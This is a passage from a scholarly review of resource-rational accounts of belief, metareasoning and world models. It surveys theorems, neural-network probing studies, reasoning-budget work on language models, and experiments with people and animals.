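They also simulated a sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. The one-second network was right about 59% of the time, and accuracy rose quickly with running time, to about 99% at five seconds. Letters arrived at random, and both the best sequence and the best single network performed best at around six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second with no extra computing resources. Its advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

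An agent can allocate its thinking efficiently without representing that thinking. This machine gives rough answers when hurried and better ones when it has time, but it needs no inner state that represents its networks, their accuracy or their running times. Those figures appear only in the designer's calculation.

The schedule treats every letter alike. Suppose instead that there is no deadline, each second of computing subtracts 0.05 from the result, and half the letters are typed. The fast network reads 95% of typed letters and 20% of handwritten ones, while the slow network reads 99% and 90%. The best fixed program runs the slow network on everything and averages a net result of 0.695. A machine that used the fast network for typed letters and the slow one for handwritten letters would average 0.775. Identifying the kind of letter first is therefore worthwhile if it takes up to 1.6 seconds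 per letter.

This machine decides at run time how to think, but it still doesn't have to represent its thinking. It needs only a detector for handwriting and a link from that detector to the slow network, like the link from a frog's fly signal to its strike.

### When to represent one's own thinking

Icard counts control as metareasoning only if it uses representations of the agent's own representations and operations. The argument for having such representations resembles the argument for keeping beliefs and desires separate.

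Suppose an agent faces 20 kinds of problem and has 5 methods of thinking about them. The stakes and the time pressure each have 10 possible levels. If the agent stored the best method for every combination of problem, stakes and time pressure, it would need 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 entries. It could instead store two numbers for each method on each kind of problem, how well the method works and how long it takes, which is 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 numbers. It would then combine these with the current stakes and time pressure to choose a method.

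The second agent has to compare five methods at each choice, so its savings must outweigh this extra work. If the stakes and the time pressure never changed, the first agent would need only 20 entries, and storing 200 numbers would be wasteful. The second agent has a larger advantage when its methods change. If tiredness doubles the time one method takes, the second agent has to correct at most 20 numbers, whereas any of the first agent's 2,000 entries might be wrong. Explicit self-representation is therefore most useful to an agent that has varied tasks and many methods, and whose methods change in how much time or effort they take.

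Fixed priorities may also fail for another reason, which Hay and colleagues illustrate with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely. The third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option reduces the net result by 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should start by investigating the first, which gives an expected net result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first. The best thing to think about therefore depends on the other options, even when they have no bearing on the facts in question, so an agent can't simply score each line of thought separately and pursue the highest.

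Language models provide a recent test of both approaches because many write out their reasoning, in units called tokens, before answering. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method of De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards reasoning for raising the log probability of the correct answer and penalises each token. The trained models reason less on easier problems. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning, and its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models one token budget for several problems and taught them to predict how much reasoning each problem would take and whether to attempt it. Their method scored up to 417% higher in mathematics than the strongest alternative using the same underlying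 model. Models can waste computation without such training, and *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration it across questions. *MetaCtrl* (2026) attributes overthinking to poor metareasoning and adds a separate controller that keeps reassessing whether to continue. Kassenaar and colleagues' model may have learnt only to match the look of a problem to a way of answering, like the sorter with the handwriting detector. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) instead decides explicitly what work is worth doing. Tested with three frontier models on four benchmarks, it did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets than agents without this step. It also often kept improving with more computation where those agents levelled off, as one would expect if explicit metareasoning is more useful when there is more thinking to allocate.

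### How many ways of thinking

The discussion so far has taken the agent's methods as given. But a designer also has to decide how many to include, because each additional method makes it harder to choose among them. Many psychologists divide human thinking into a fast system that makes more errors and a slow, accurate one. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, ask whether limited resources could explain why there would be two systems.

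The following made-up figures show how the number of systems could affect an agent that meets problems of varying difficulty. With more systems, the agent can match its thinking more closely to the problem, but each extra system improves the match less than the one before.

| Number of systems | Average result before the cost of choosing | Net result if each extra system adds 0.5 to that cost | Net result if it adds 1 | Net result if it adds 2.5 |
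|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The best number of systems here is three, two or one, depending on how much effort it takes to choose between them. If all the problems were equally difficult, one well-chosen system would be enough even if choosing took no effort.

In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), an earlier version of the work, Milli and colleagues calculated the best number of cognitive systems for simulated agents that either made a single choice between two alternatives or planned a series of actions with uncertain results. In both settings, the best number depended on how varied the environment was and on the resources needed to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and made more errors, and the other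 was slow and accurate. In the 2021 paper, Milli and colleagues find a plausible range of conditions under which the fast system should not deliberate at all.

These results come from models, so they can't show that human thinking really divides into two systems. They do explain why the two systems should differ so much, which many dual-process theories take for granted. If an agent can have only two systems, a second one similar to the first would add little. The results also depend on how much effort the modeller assumes it takes to choose between systems. An agent that could choose by an easily read cue, such as the look of handwriting, could manage more systems than one that had to examine each problem first.

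### Evidence from people

Experiments on planning give more direct evidence that people allocate their thinking well. In a study by Callaway and colleagues (2022), people saw a set of possible routes whose gains and losses were hidden, and used the mouse to uncover these values before choosing a route. What they uncovered, and in what order, showed some of the possibilities they were considering. The study's model treats each uncovering as a computation. As Oh and Gobet explain, the value of each computation depends partly on the later ones it makes possible, so the model avoids the myopic climber's mistake.

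Callaway and colleagues found that best-first search, which always explores further along the route that looks best so far, is close to optimal in some environments but not in others. People changed how they planned between environments, broadly as the optimal model did, and no single rule of thumb matched their behaviour in all of them. They also departed from the model systematically, perhaps because they have limits that it leaves out. Uncovering numbers with a mouse is easier to keep track of than imagining consequences, so people may ration their thinking less well when nothing on a screen shows how much they have done.

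Memory provides a different kind of evidence. Someone who can't quite recall a name often has a feeling about whether she knows it. Suppose recalling the name is worth 10 to her and searching for it takes effort worth 2. If the feeling is strong and such searches succeed 60% of the time, the expected net value of searching is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If the feeling is weak and they succeed 5% of the time, the net value is −1.5. Without the feeling, she would have to treat both cases alike.

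In 2024 Callaway and colleagues modelled recall as a search that a person can abandon at any time, and tested the model in two experiments. People reported stronger memories for things they were more likely to recall. They gave up sooner when a search was unlikely to succeed, and concentrated on stronger memories when they had a choice. This is good evidence of monitoring as well as control, because people's reports about their memory matched how they directed their effort.

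People can also make mistakes when their monitoring works properly. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A variety of measures now suggest that these people are aware they might be wrong, although psychologists first thought that they failed to notice.

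It may be rational for them not to check. Suppose that checking loses a person 1 unit of value and a wrong answer loses her 10. If answers that come to mind this easily are wrong 5% of the time, leaving one unchecked loses her 0.5 units on average, so she should accept them even though some will be wrong. If a feeling of doubt marks out the answers that are wrong 30% of the time, she should check those, because leaving one unchecked would lose her 3 units on average. Thorstad concludes that people may control their thinking rationally here even though they reason badly and reach an irrational belief. That depends on the figures, because a person whose doubts were this reliable and who still never checked would be controlling her thinking badly.

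These feelings need not involve any beliefs about thinking. Thorstad notes an increasingly popular view that people, and perhaps some other animals, regulate their thinking largely by responding to such feelings. Like the frog's fly signal, a feeling of doubt might both indicate that an answer is unreliable and prompt a person to check it. This demands far less than judging one's own judgements, an ability Grice gave his later creatures. People can also tell one another how sure they are, which might be a separate reason for having a sense of confidence.

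To find out whether people represent their ways of thinking more explicitly, experimenters could borrow a technique from research on beliefs and desires. They could teach people two methods for solving a problem, tell them that one now takes three times as long, and see which they choose before trying either again. People who store how long each method takes can switch at once, while those who rely on habit, or on how a method feels to use, would have to try the slow one first.

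## Evidence that some structure is inevitable

Belief, intention and metacognition can each justify the resources they use, but another design might do just as well. To claim that a structure is inevitable, one therefore has to specify the tasks and the kinds of agent, and then show that every agent of those kinds that does the tasks well has the structure. This can be shown by proof. Without a proof, one can check whether agents that developed separately keep ending up with the same structure. The main proofs concern memory and knowledge of the environment, not intentions or metacognition.

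### Histories a machine has to tell apart

Automata theory provides the firmest result. Suppose two histories of observations call for different acts, either immediately or after the same further observations. A machine that was in the same internal state after both histories would go on to act the same way and be wrong in one case, so it needs a different state for each. The smallest machine that can carry out a strategy has exactly as many states as there are groups of histories that it must tell apart in this way. This is a version of a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s.

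Suppose a jay has hidden food in some of ten places. Snow will cover all but one of them, and the jay should dig at the remaining place only if there is food there. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of places with food, and any two differ in at least one place, which might be the one that stays clear. So a jay that always digs correctly must have at least 1,024 possible internal states when the snow comes, which requires ten bits of memory.

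The theorem covers every deterministic machine, whatever its parts, but it doesn't specify how the jay arranges its ten bits. Ten separate memories, one for each place, would resemble beliefs, but 1,024 states with no parts in common would work equally well.

The bound also applies to a strategy, and a task may have more than one good strategy. Machado's pigeons, for example, did nearly as well by pecking at random as they would have with the eight-state cycle.

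### The good regulator theorem

In their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved a theorem about regulators. A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as an air conditioner does with room temperature. In their setup, the regulator responds to the state of the system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulators always give the same response to the same state. They call such a regulator a model because its responses correspond to the system's states.

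Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. Suppose heating keeps a room at 20 degrees on cold days and cooling does so on hot days, while on mild days the room stays at 20 degrees whether or not a fan is on. A regulator that tossed a coin to decide about the fan would still be good, but it would not be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because the weather would not fully determine what it did. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex, so their theorem covers only some good regulators. Some very uninteresting regulators also qualify as models, such as one that never does anything in a building so well insulated that the room always stays at 20 degrees.

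Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator in their setting, including those that can't observe everything. Suppose that when a thermostat is working properly, the room is between 18 and 21 degrees while the heating is on and between 19 and 22 while it is off. An observer can then treat the "on" state as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and the "off" state as the belief that it is between 19 and 22. The theorem guarantees that beliefs assigned this way change consistently with what the regulator senses and does.

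However, the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer assigns to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial in this way, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. An interpretationist about belief could welcome this, but the theorem does not show that a regulator needs an inner state that functions as a belief.

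### Choosing well when conditions change

More recent theorems assume a more demanding kind of success. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment where some variables cause others. The decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. Conditions can change in many ways. For example, a variable might be fixed at one value, shifted or reversed, or several such changes might each have a known probability. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions.

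The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility in those conditions minus the expected utility of its own choice. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices are almost always enough to work out the whole causal network of variables that affect its utility, including the probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average, so it never changes the best decision.

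The proof recovers a probability from the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit for correctly betting whether a lawn will be wet. A researcher wants to know how likely the lawn is to be wet when the sprinkler is on, and the true probability is 0.8. The researcher tells the agent that someone will dry the lawn with probability q, and that otherwise the sprinkler will be on. The lawn will then be wet with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). An agent with no regret bets on "wet" as long as this is more than 0.5, so it switches to "dry" at q = 0.375. From this the researcher can calculate that the probability is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the sprinkler off would show whether the sprinkler affects whether the lawn is wet.

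An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so the researcher can conclude only that the probability is between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the choices of an agent with a small regret determine an approximate network, which may leave out weak causal links. For small regrets, the errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a strong requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that agents coping with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less of it.

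### Reaching goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. A goal is either a sequence of things to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. The agent can see which state it is in and chooses its actions deterministically.

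Their regret condition is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. Let P be the probability that a certain act in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

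|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The largest possible error therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more successful or can achieve deeper goals.

| Depth of goals (n) | Permitted shortfall (δ) | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.022 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain fairly accurate information if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the error in that information can easily exceed the probability, so an imperfect agent need not have learnt much about rare events.

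The method of recovering P̂ resembles the bets on the lawn. Suppose a nut falls 70% of the time when a crow shakes a certain branch. A researcher gives the crow the goal of shaking the branch 20 times and getting either at most r nuts or more than r nuts, and the crow has to commit to one of these with its first act. The probability of getting at most 13 nuts is 39%, and the probability of getting at most 14 is 58%. A perfect crow therefore chooses "more than r" for every r up to 13 and "at most r" from 14 onwards, and the researcher can estimate the probability as 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. If δ were 0.4, the crow might switch at 13, 14 or 15, which would give an estimate between 0.65 and 0.75.

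The result is different for agents with only one-step goals, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which act is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. If a frog only ever has to catch the fly in front of it, the theorem gives no reason to expect the frog to have a model of its pond.

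Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the regret condition. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with low average error, provided the agents had low average regret on deep goals.

Pursuing new goals takes less knowledge than coping with new conditions. In a fixed environment, someone who knows what each action leads to can plan for any goal, even if she doesn't know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. She would need to know that if something interfered with one of the events.

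### Information is not yet belief

These theorems show that a researcher can recover information about the world from a competent agent, but not that the agent stores the information in separate states that it can use for many purposes. One crow might remember that nuts fall 70% of the time and work out what to do for each either-or goal. Another might have a separate reflex for each of the 21 goals, from r = 0 to r = 20. If they make the same choices, the researcher will recover the same probability from both. The difference would show if the probability changed, because the first crow would have to correct one number, while the second would have to correct several reflexes.

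A large enough lookup table would also satisfy the theorems. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their result goes further than Savage's in one respect, because the probabilities it recovers must be close to the truth, whereas Savage's theorem allows them to be wildly wrong.

Neither theorem depends on scarce resources. In Icard's formula, both concern U(π), the agent's success at its task, and would hold even if C(π), the resources it uses, were zero. An agent with unlimited memory would have to contain the same information as one with little memory. The agent needs the information to be competent, but the need to save resources may explain why it would store that information once and reuse it instead of spreading it over thousands of separate responses.

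### Less capable and less informed agents

The regret condition is hard to satisfy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent that considers only its goal and its current state will fall short on some deep enough goal. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to get through each step will have less than 1% of the best agent's success rate after 500 steps. This result is a stronger objection to the way Richens and colleagues state their theorem than to their proof, which uses only n of the goals.

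Lu and colleagues propose examining an agent's knowledge one piece at a time. An agent that shops online might know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but be completely wrong about pages it never needs. If it does well on goals that test one particular step, its choices determine the probability for that step, with an error of at most 0.025 when the goal depth is 49, δ is 0.05 and the true probability is one half. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check what an agent knows but not to learn something new from the agent. On this view, competence makes accurate knowledge inevitable for the steps that the agent's success depends on.

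*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is less than one half. With a higher δ, an agent could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal, and nothing could be inferred from its choices.

The extension also covers agents that can't see everything, including those to which every state looks the same. Even these agents must know something about their environment, because the goals refer to the actual states and an agent can achieve one without realising it. There is also no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that an agent might not need this knowledge if speed mattered, and would not need it if the goals referred only to what it can observe.

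Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent has low average regret and derives a limit on how much it can forget. Suppose a bird has heard one of two calls, and the hedge now looks the same in either case. After one call there is an 80% chance that a hawk will appear, and after the other there is a 20% chance. A bird that remembers the call can predict correctly 80% of the time. A bird that has forgotten it will be right only half the time, averaged over the two calls, however it guesses, so its regret is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If such cases make up a tenth of the tests, forgetting adds at least 0.0375 to the bird's average regret, so a bird with less regret than that can't have forgotten the call every time. This is like the result from automata theory, except that it allows for mistakes and random behaviour.

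Nayebi also shows that the memory an agent needs depends on the bets it faces. If all its bets are at even odds, it needs to know only which outcome is more likely, and will make the same choice whether the probability is 60% or 90%. If the odds vary, a researcher can estimate the probability from the agent's choices. For an agent with no regret that faces ten evenly spaced levels of odds, the typical error of this estimate is at most 0.05. So an agent that always faced the same stakes could manage with something like outright beliefs, while one whose stakes varied would need information about degrees of probability.

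Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and no more memory than the tests require, their memories must match except for the labels. But an agent with spare memory might also keep many other kinds of information.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a path forks at a spot that looks the same in two valleys, and the safe branch is on the left in one valley and on the right in the other. Taking the wrong branch loses the agent 10 units. If its regret in each valley is at most 1 unit, it can take the wrong branch at most 10% of the time. The agent has only its memory to tell the valleys apart, so someone who could see that memory at the fork could name the valley correctly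 at least 90% of the time.

This doesn't mean the memory contains a map of either valley. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode what each act leads to if the memory is also good enough to predict the agent's success at a range of simple one-step tests. That condition accounts for much of the result, because an agent that can predict the results of all those tests already has something close to a model.

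### Structure that networks developed in training

To study how a trained neural network stores knowledge, researchers often use a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. They usually decide in advance what the probe should predict, so, as Richens and colleagues note, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. A better test is to alter the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

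Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study by Li and colleagues that included such a test. A network learnt to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board, yet its internal activity represented the position on the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, even when that position was unlike any in its training. The network was therefore using one representation to predict many different moves. The result also fits the resource argument, because there are far too many possible games for the network to have stored a separate answer for each.

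Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for credences in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from a source with a few hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. For a source with three hidden states, each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's activity with a linear probe. With another source, the activity also distinguished between sets of probabilities that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

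A network that predicts perfectly must distinguish between sequences that have different futures, by the same argument as for the jay. But it need not arrange them in the same pattern as the ideal probabilities, so finding that pattern is evidence about how the network stores information as well as what it stores. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers measured the network's activity without altering it. These states also lack one mark of belief because they serve only one task, predicting symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later found that a transformer's design affects how it updates its internal states, so a single layer carries out a constrained version of the ideal calculation.

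Mikulik and colleagues (2020) studied networks with memory that learnt from many gambling and prediction problems. In one kind, a network might see tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely to begin with, the best prediction after seven heads in ten tosses is that the chance of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 67%. The networks' behaviour came close to the ideal, though nobody had programmed this formula into them. The researchers also learnt to translate between the internal states of a network and those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and found that the translated states led to similar behaviour. This goes further than comparing the two agents' choices, though automata theory already implies that two small enough machines with the same strategy must have matching states.

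The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learnt to play by trial and error, without being given a model of the game. Probes of the network's activity could predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. When the researchers added activity that represented a different route, the network tended to follow that route, so the plans it represented were helping to cause its moves.

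Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of the same design sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, and did so less when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move. It seems to have learnt to gain time to think, though it could do this without representing its own thinking. In later work, they found that it plans by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropping those that run into obstacles.

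These plans are more than a list of responses to each position, but they may not be intentions in Bratman's sense, which must also resist reconsideration. The studies provide only limited evidence of convergence, because both used a type of network designed to repeat its computation several times before each move, which makes planning easier to learn. Finding the same structure in networks of quite different designs would be stronger evidence that good play requires it.

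### Similar memories in distant animals

Distantly related animals provide another test, because a trait that evolved separately in several lineages is less likely to be an accident of one animal's history. In experiments in the late 1990s, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts in one place and dog food in another. Jays that then ate their fill of one food searched where they had hidden the other. They still remembered where each food was but wanted one of them less, as one would expect if they kept beliefs and desires separate. Rats show a similar ability. After a food they learned to get by pressing a lever makes them ill, they press the lever less, even before it has given them that food again.

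The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, so jays and rats might have evolved this ability independently or inherited it from a common ancestor. Cuttlefish are a more informative comparison, because their lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and the common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system. In 2013 Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues taught cuttlefish that crab was replenished in one place after one hour, and shrimp, which they preferred, in another place after three. The cuttlefish learnt to go to the right place for the time that had passed, which required them to keep track of what they had eaten, where and how long ago. But the researchers did not change what the cuttlefish wanted, so the experiment is evidence of lasting memory and not of separate beliefs and desires.

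Sea slugs are molluscs too, and they have survived without any known behaviour that requires memories like these. Such memories could therefore be inevitable only for animals whose way of life is as demanding as a cuttlefish's.

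## Reasons to think the derivations show only plausibility

The theorems about world models don't cover intentions or thinking about one's own thoughts, and Icard does not claim to fill that gap. He calls his chapter on creature construction a "speculative, preliminary gesture" and says such work is usually less exact than experimental work on resource rationality. He accepts the plausibility claim for propositional attitudes. Some objections to the method count only against the inevitability claim, but others make even plausibility harder to establish.

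### Making any behaviour optimal

Icard thinks the most formidable challenge is triviality. Any behaviour is optimal under some description of the task. Hitting your thumb with a hammer, for example, is good performance if your task is to hit your thumb. Doyle (1989) makes a similar point about mental states in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, allowing that it may be possible to interpret any set of histories as those of a sufficiently complex rational agent.

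Bowers and Davis make the best-known version of the complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They criticize the theory that people perceive and reason almost as well as the laws of probability allow. They argue that modellers can adjust the probabilities and utilities they attribute to people until nearly any result looks optimal. In one study they discuss, goalkeepers saved the most penalties when they waited to see where the ball was going, but they nearly always jumped early. The researchers suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal if he hasn't jumped, so jumping is optimal once his feelings count. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable. But if the goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, because it prevents the most goals.

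The size-weight illusion shows how much can depend on such assumptions. In one version, a heavy box lifted alone feels heavier than the same box stacked with two light boxes of the same size, although the stack must weigh more. Lieder and Griffiths reply to Mandelbaum and colleagues that a simple model can produce the illusion. In it, people estimate an object's volume and density, adjust both towards what is usual, and multiply them to get its weight.

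Suppose the heavy box weighs 240 grams and each light box weighs 30. If one box is the unit of volume, the heavy box has a volume of 1 and a density of 240, and the stack has a volume of 3 and a density of 100. Let the usual volume be 2 and the usual density 170.

| How far the estimates move towards the usual values | Heavy box alone | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 240 g | 300 g |
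| Volume three quarters of the way, density one quarter | 389 g | 264 g |
| Both halfway | 308 g | 338 g |

The illusion appears in the second row but not the third. The model therefore explains the illusion only if there is separate evidence about how strongly people adjust each estimate.

Theories of resource rationality can be adjusted in even more ways. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that these theories add two degrees of freedom to earlier models: the resources an agent has and the penalty for using them. They see this as an advantage for explaining how people differ, including how children change as they grow up, but it also gives a theorist two more ways to explain away a failed prediction.

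In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) answer by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model of a particular task can be false. A framework, such as the germ theory of disease, is a set of tools for building models, and scientists judge it by whether its models keep making successful new predictions. They add that modellers can measure their assumptions separately. In a study of everyday predictions, for example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum estimated the relevant probabilities from data and used them to derive the model's predictions.

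Griffiths and colleagues also say that the aim is usually to explain behaviour, not to show that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012) respond that, in practice, researchers treat a model's success as evidence both that it explains behaviour and that people are optimal.

### Which cost to count

Which of two designs is better can depend entirely on which resource is measured. Suppose a pigeon can earn food worth 10 units in either of two ways. It can peck whichever of two keys lights up, with the lights coming on at random and equally often. Or it can ignore the lights and repeat a fixed cycle of eight pecks. Following the lights takes two internal states and one bit of information, while repeating the cycle takes eight states and no information about the lights.

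| What the theorist subtracts | Following the lights | Repeating the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units per bit | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 units per internal state | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 5 | 6 |

The best pigeon carries out something like a memorised plan if the model penalises only information, and responds to what it sees if the model penalises only internal states. If the model penalises both, the best design still depends on the size of the penalties, because following the lights becomes better once the penalty for a state exceeds two thirds of a unit. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes a similar pattern in models of how people approximate ideal reasoning. The best behaviour may be a rule of thumb or a muted response to new evidence, depending on how the model penalises cognition.

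The natural remedy is to find out what resources thinking uses before asking which design is best. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers should either base the limits they assume on experiments or test those limits afterwards. Icard adds that a successful analysis supports its own assumptions if they were already plausible and the predictions were specific.

He gives the example of anchoring. When people estimate what percentage of African countries belong to the United Nations, a number they have just seen on a roulette wheel influences their answers. In a model that Lieder and others published in 2017, a person starts from the number on the wheel and makes a series of small random adjustments, keeping those that lead to a more plausible answer. The value of making T adjustments is

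V = U − T/β

where U is the expected accuracy of the answer and β is higher when accuracy matters more compared with time. The model predicts that people will adjust further when they are paid for accuracy, and less when they are hurried or distracted. It also predicts that knowing more about the subject will reduce the bias. These predictions could have failed, but they match the experimental results.

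The researchers still had to fit β and other numbers to the data, so the evidence supports the direction of each effect better than its size. They also assumed that people have credences, so the model's success does not help explain why people have them.

Resource limits are hard to measure because poor performance can come from limited resources, a poor method or both. Lieder and Griffiths suggest assuming that people use their resources as well as possible and inferring the limits from their behaviour. This may be a good way to predict behaviour, but it can't support a derivation of belief, because a theorist who infers the limits by assuming that the existing design is the best one is bound to conclude that it is.

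Icard describes another reason to specify the problem in detail. A harder problem has fewer good solutions, so a solution that a theorist finds is more likely to resemble the one in the mind. Many devices can tell light from dark, but far fewer can recognise a face from any angle in poor light. This principle helps vision researchers, who know a good deal about the anatomy. It helps less with belief and intention, because very different designs could solve the problem facing "an agent with many goals and little memory".

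### Could evolution find the best design?

Herbert Simon, whose work inspired much of this research, came to doubt that it should involve optimisation. In 1991 he argued that the mind's solutions to hard problems are often somewhat arbitrary, and that studying bounded rationality is not studying optimisation. Lieder and Griffiths partly answered such doubts by arguing that evolution and learning have already done most of the optimising. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty of optimising from the person to evolution.

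They describe evolution's task as a search. There is a set S of situations, and the creature perceives each situation s in a fixed way, p(s). An architecture C determines what the creature does, and m scores the result from 0 to 1. Evolution has to find an architecture for which

(1/|S|) Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d

where |S| is the number of situations and the sum runs over all of them. In other words, the average score must reach a minimum v without the cost exceeding a budget d. Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational architectures.

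The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into the problem of finding an architecture. Suppose an organiser has 30 people and a list of 60 permitted teams of three, and wants to choose ten teams that include everyone exactly once. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten teams from the list. With 60 people and 120 permitted teams, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose twenty. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but no known method is fast for every list. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any such list into an evolutionary problem whose solution would reveal the right teams. A fast, reliable method for finding good architectures could therefore be used to choose teams quickly and reliably too.

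The result holds even if evolution settles for designs that are good enough, because v, the required level of performance, can be any number above zero. Rich and colleagues prove the same result for minds made of simple heuristics and for minds made entirely of specialised modules. But they prove that a mind that maximises expected utility is easy to find, because one short program that searches through every option works in any environment, although it would take too long to run for the creature to survive.

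These results depend on several assumptions. One is that P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe. If they were equal, the team problem would have a fast method too. Another is that evolution is no more powerful than other kinds of random search. Rich and colleagues defend this second assumption and say it also applies to cultural evolution. They also treat perception as fixed, but this doesn't make the problem harder, since evolution would otherwise have to produce a way of perceiving as well.

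The most important assumption here is that the search must succeed in every environment the description allows. Suppose the 30 people fall into five groups of six, and each group has twelve permitted teams that draw only on its own members. The organiser can then work through one group at a time, and since there are 66 ways to choose two teams from twelve, at most 330 checks will settle all five groups. If real environments divide up like this, evolution may find good designs quickly. Rich and colleagues think the world is probably "friendly" in some such way, but point out that this is not an explanation until someone says what makes it friendly.

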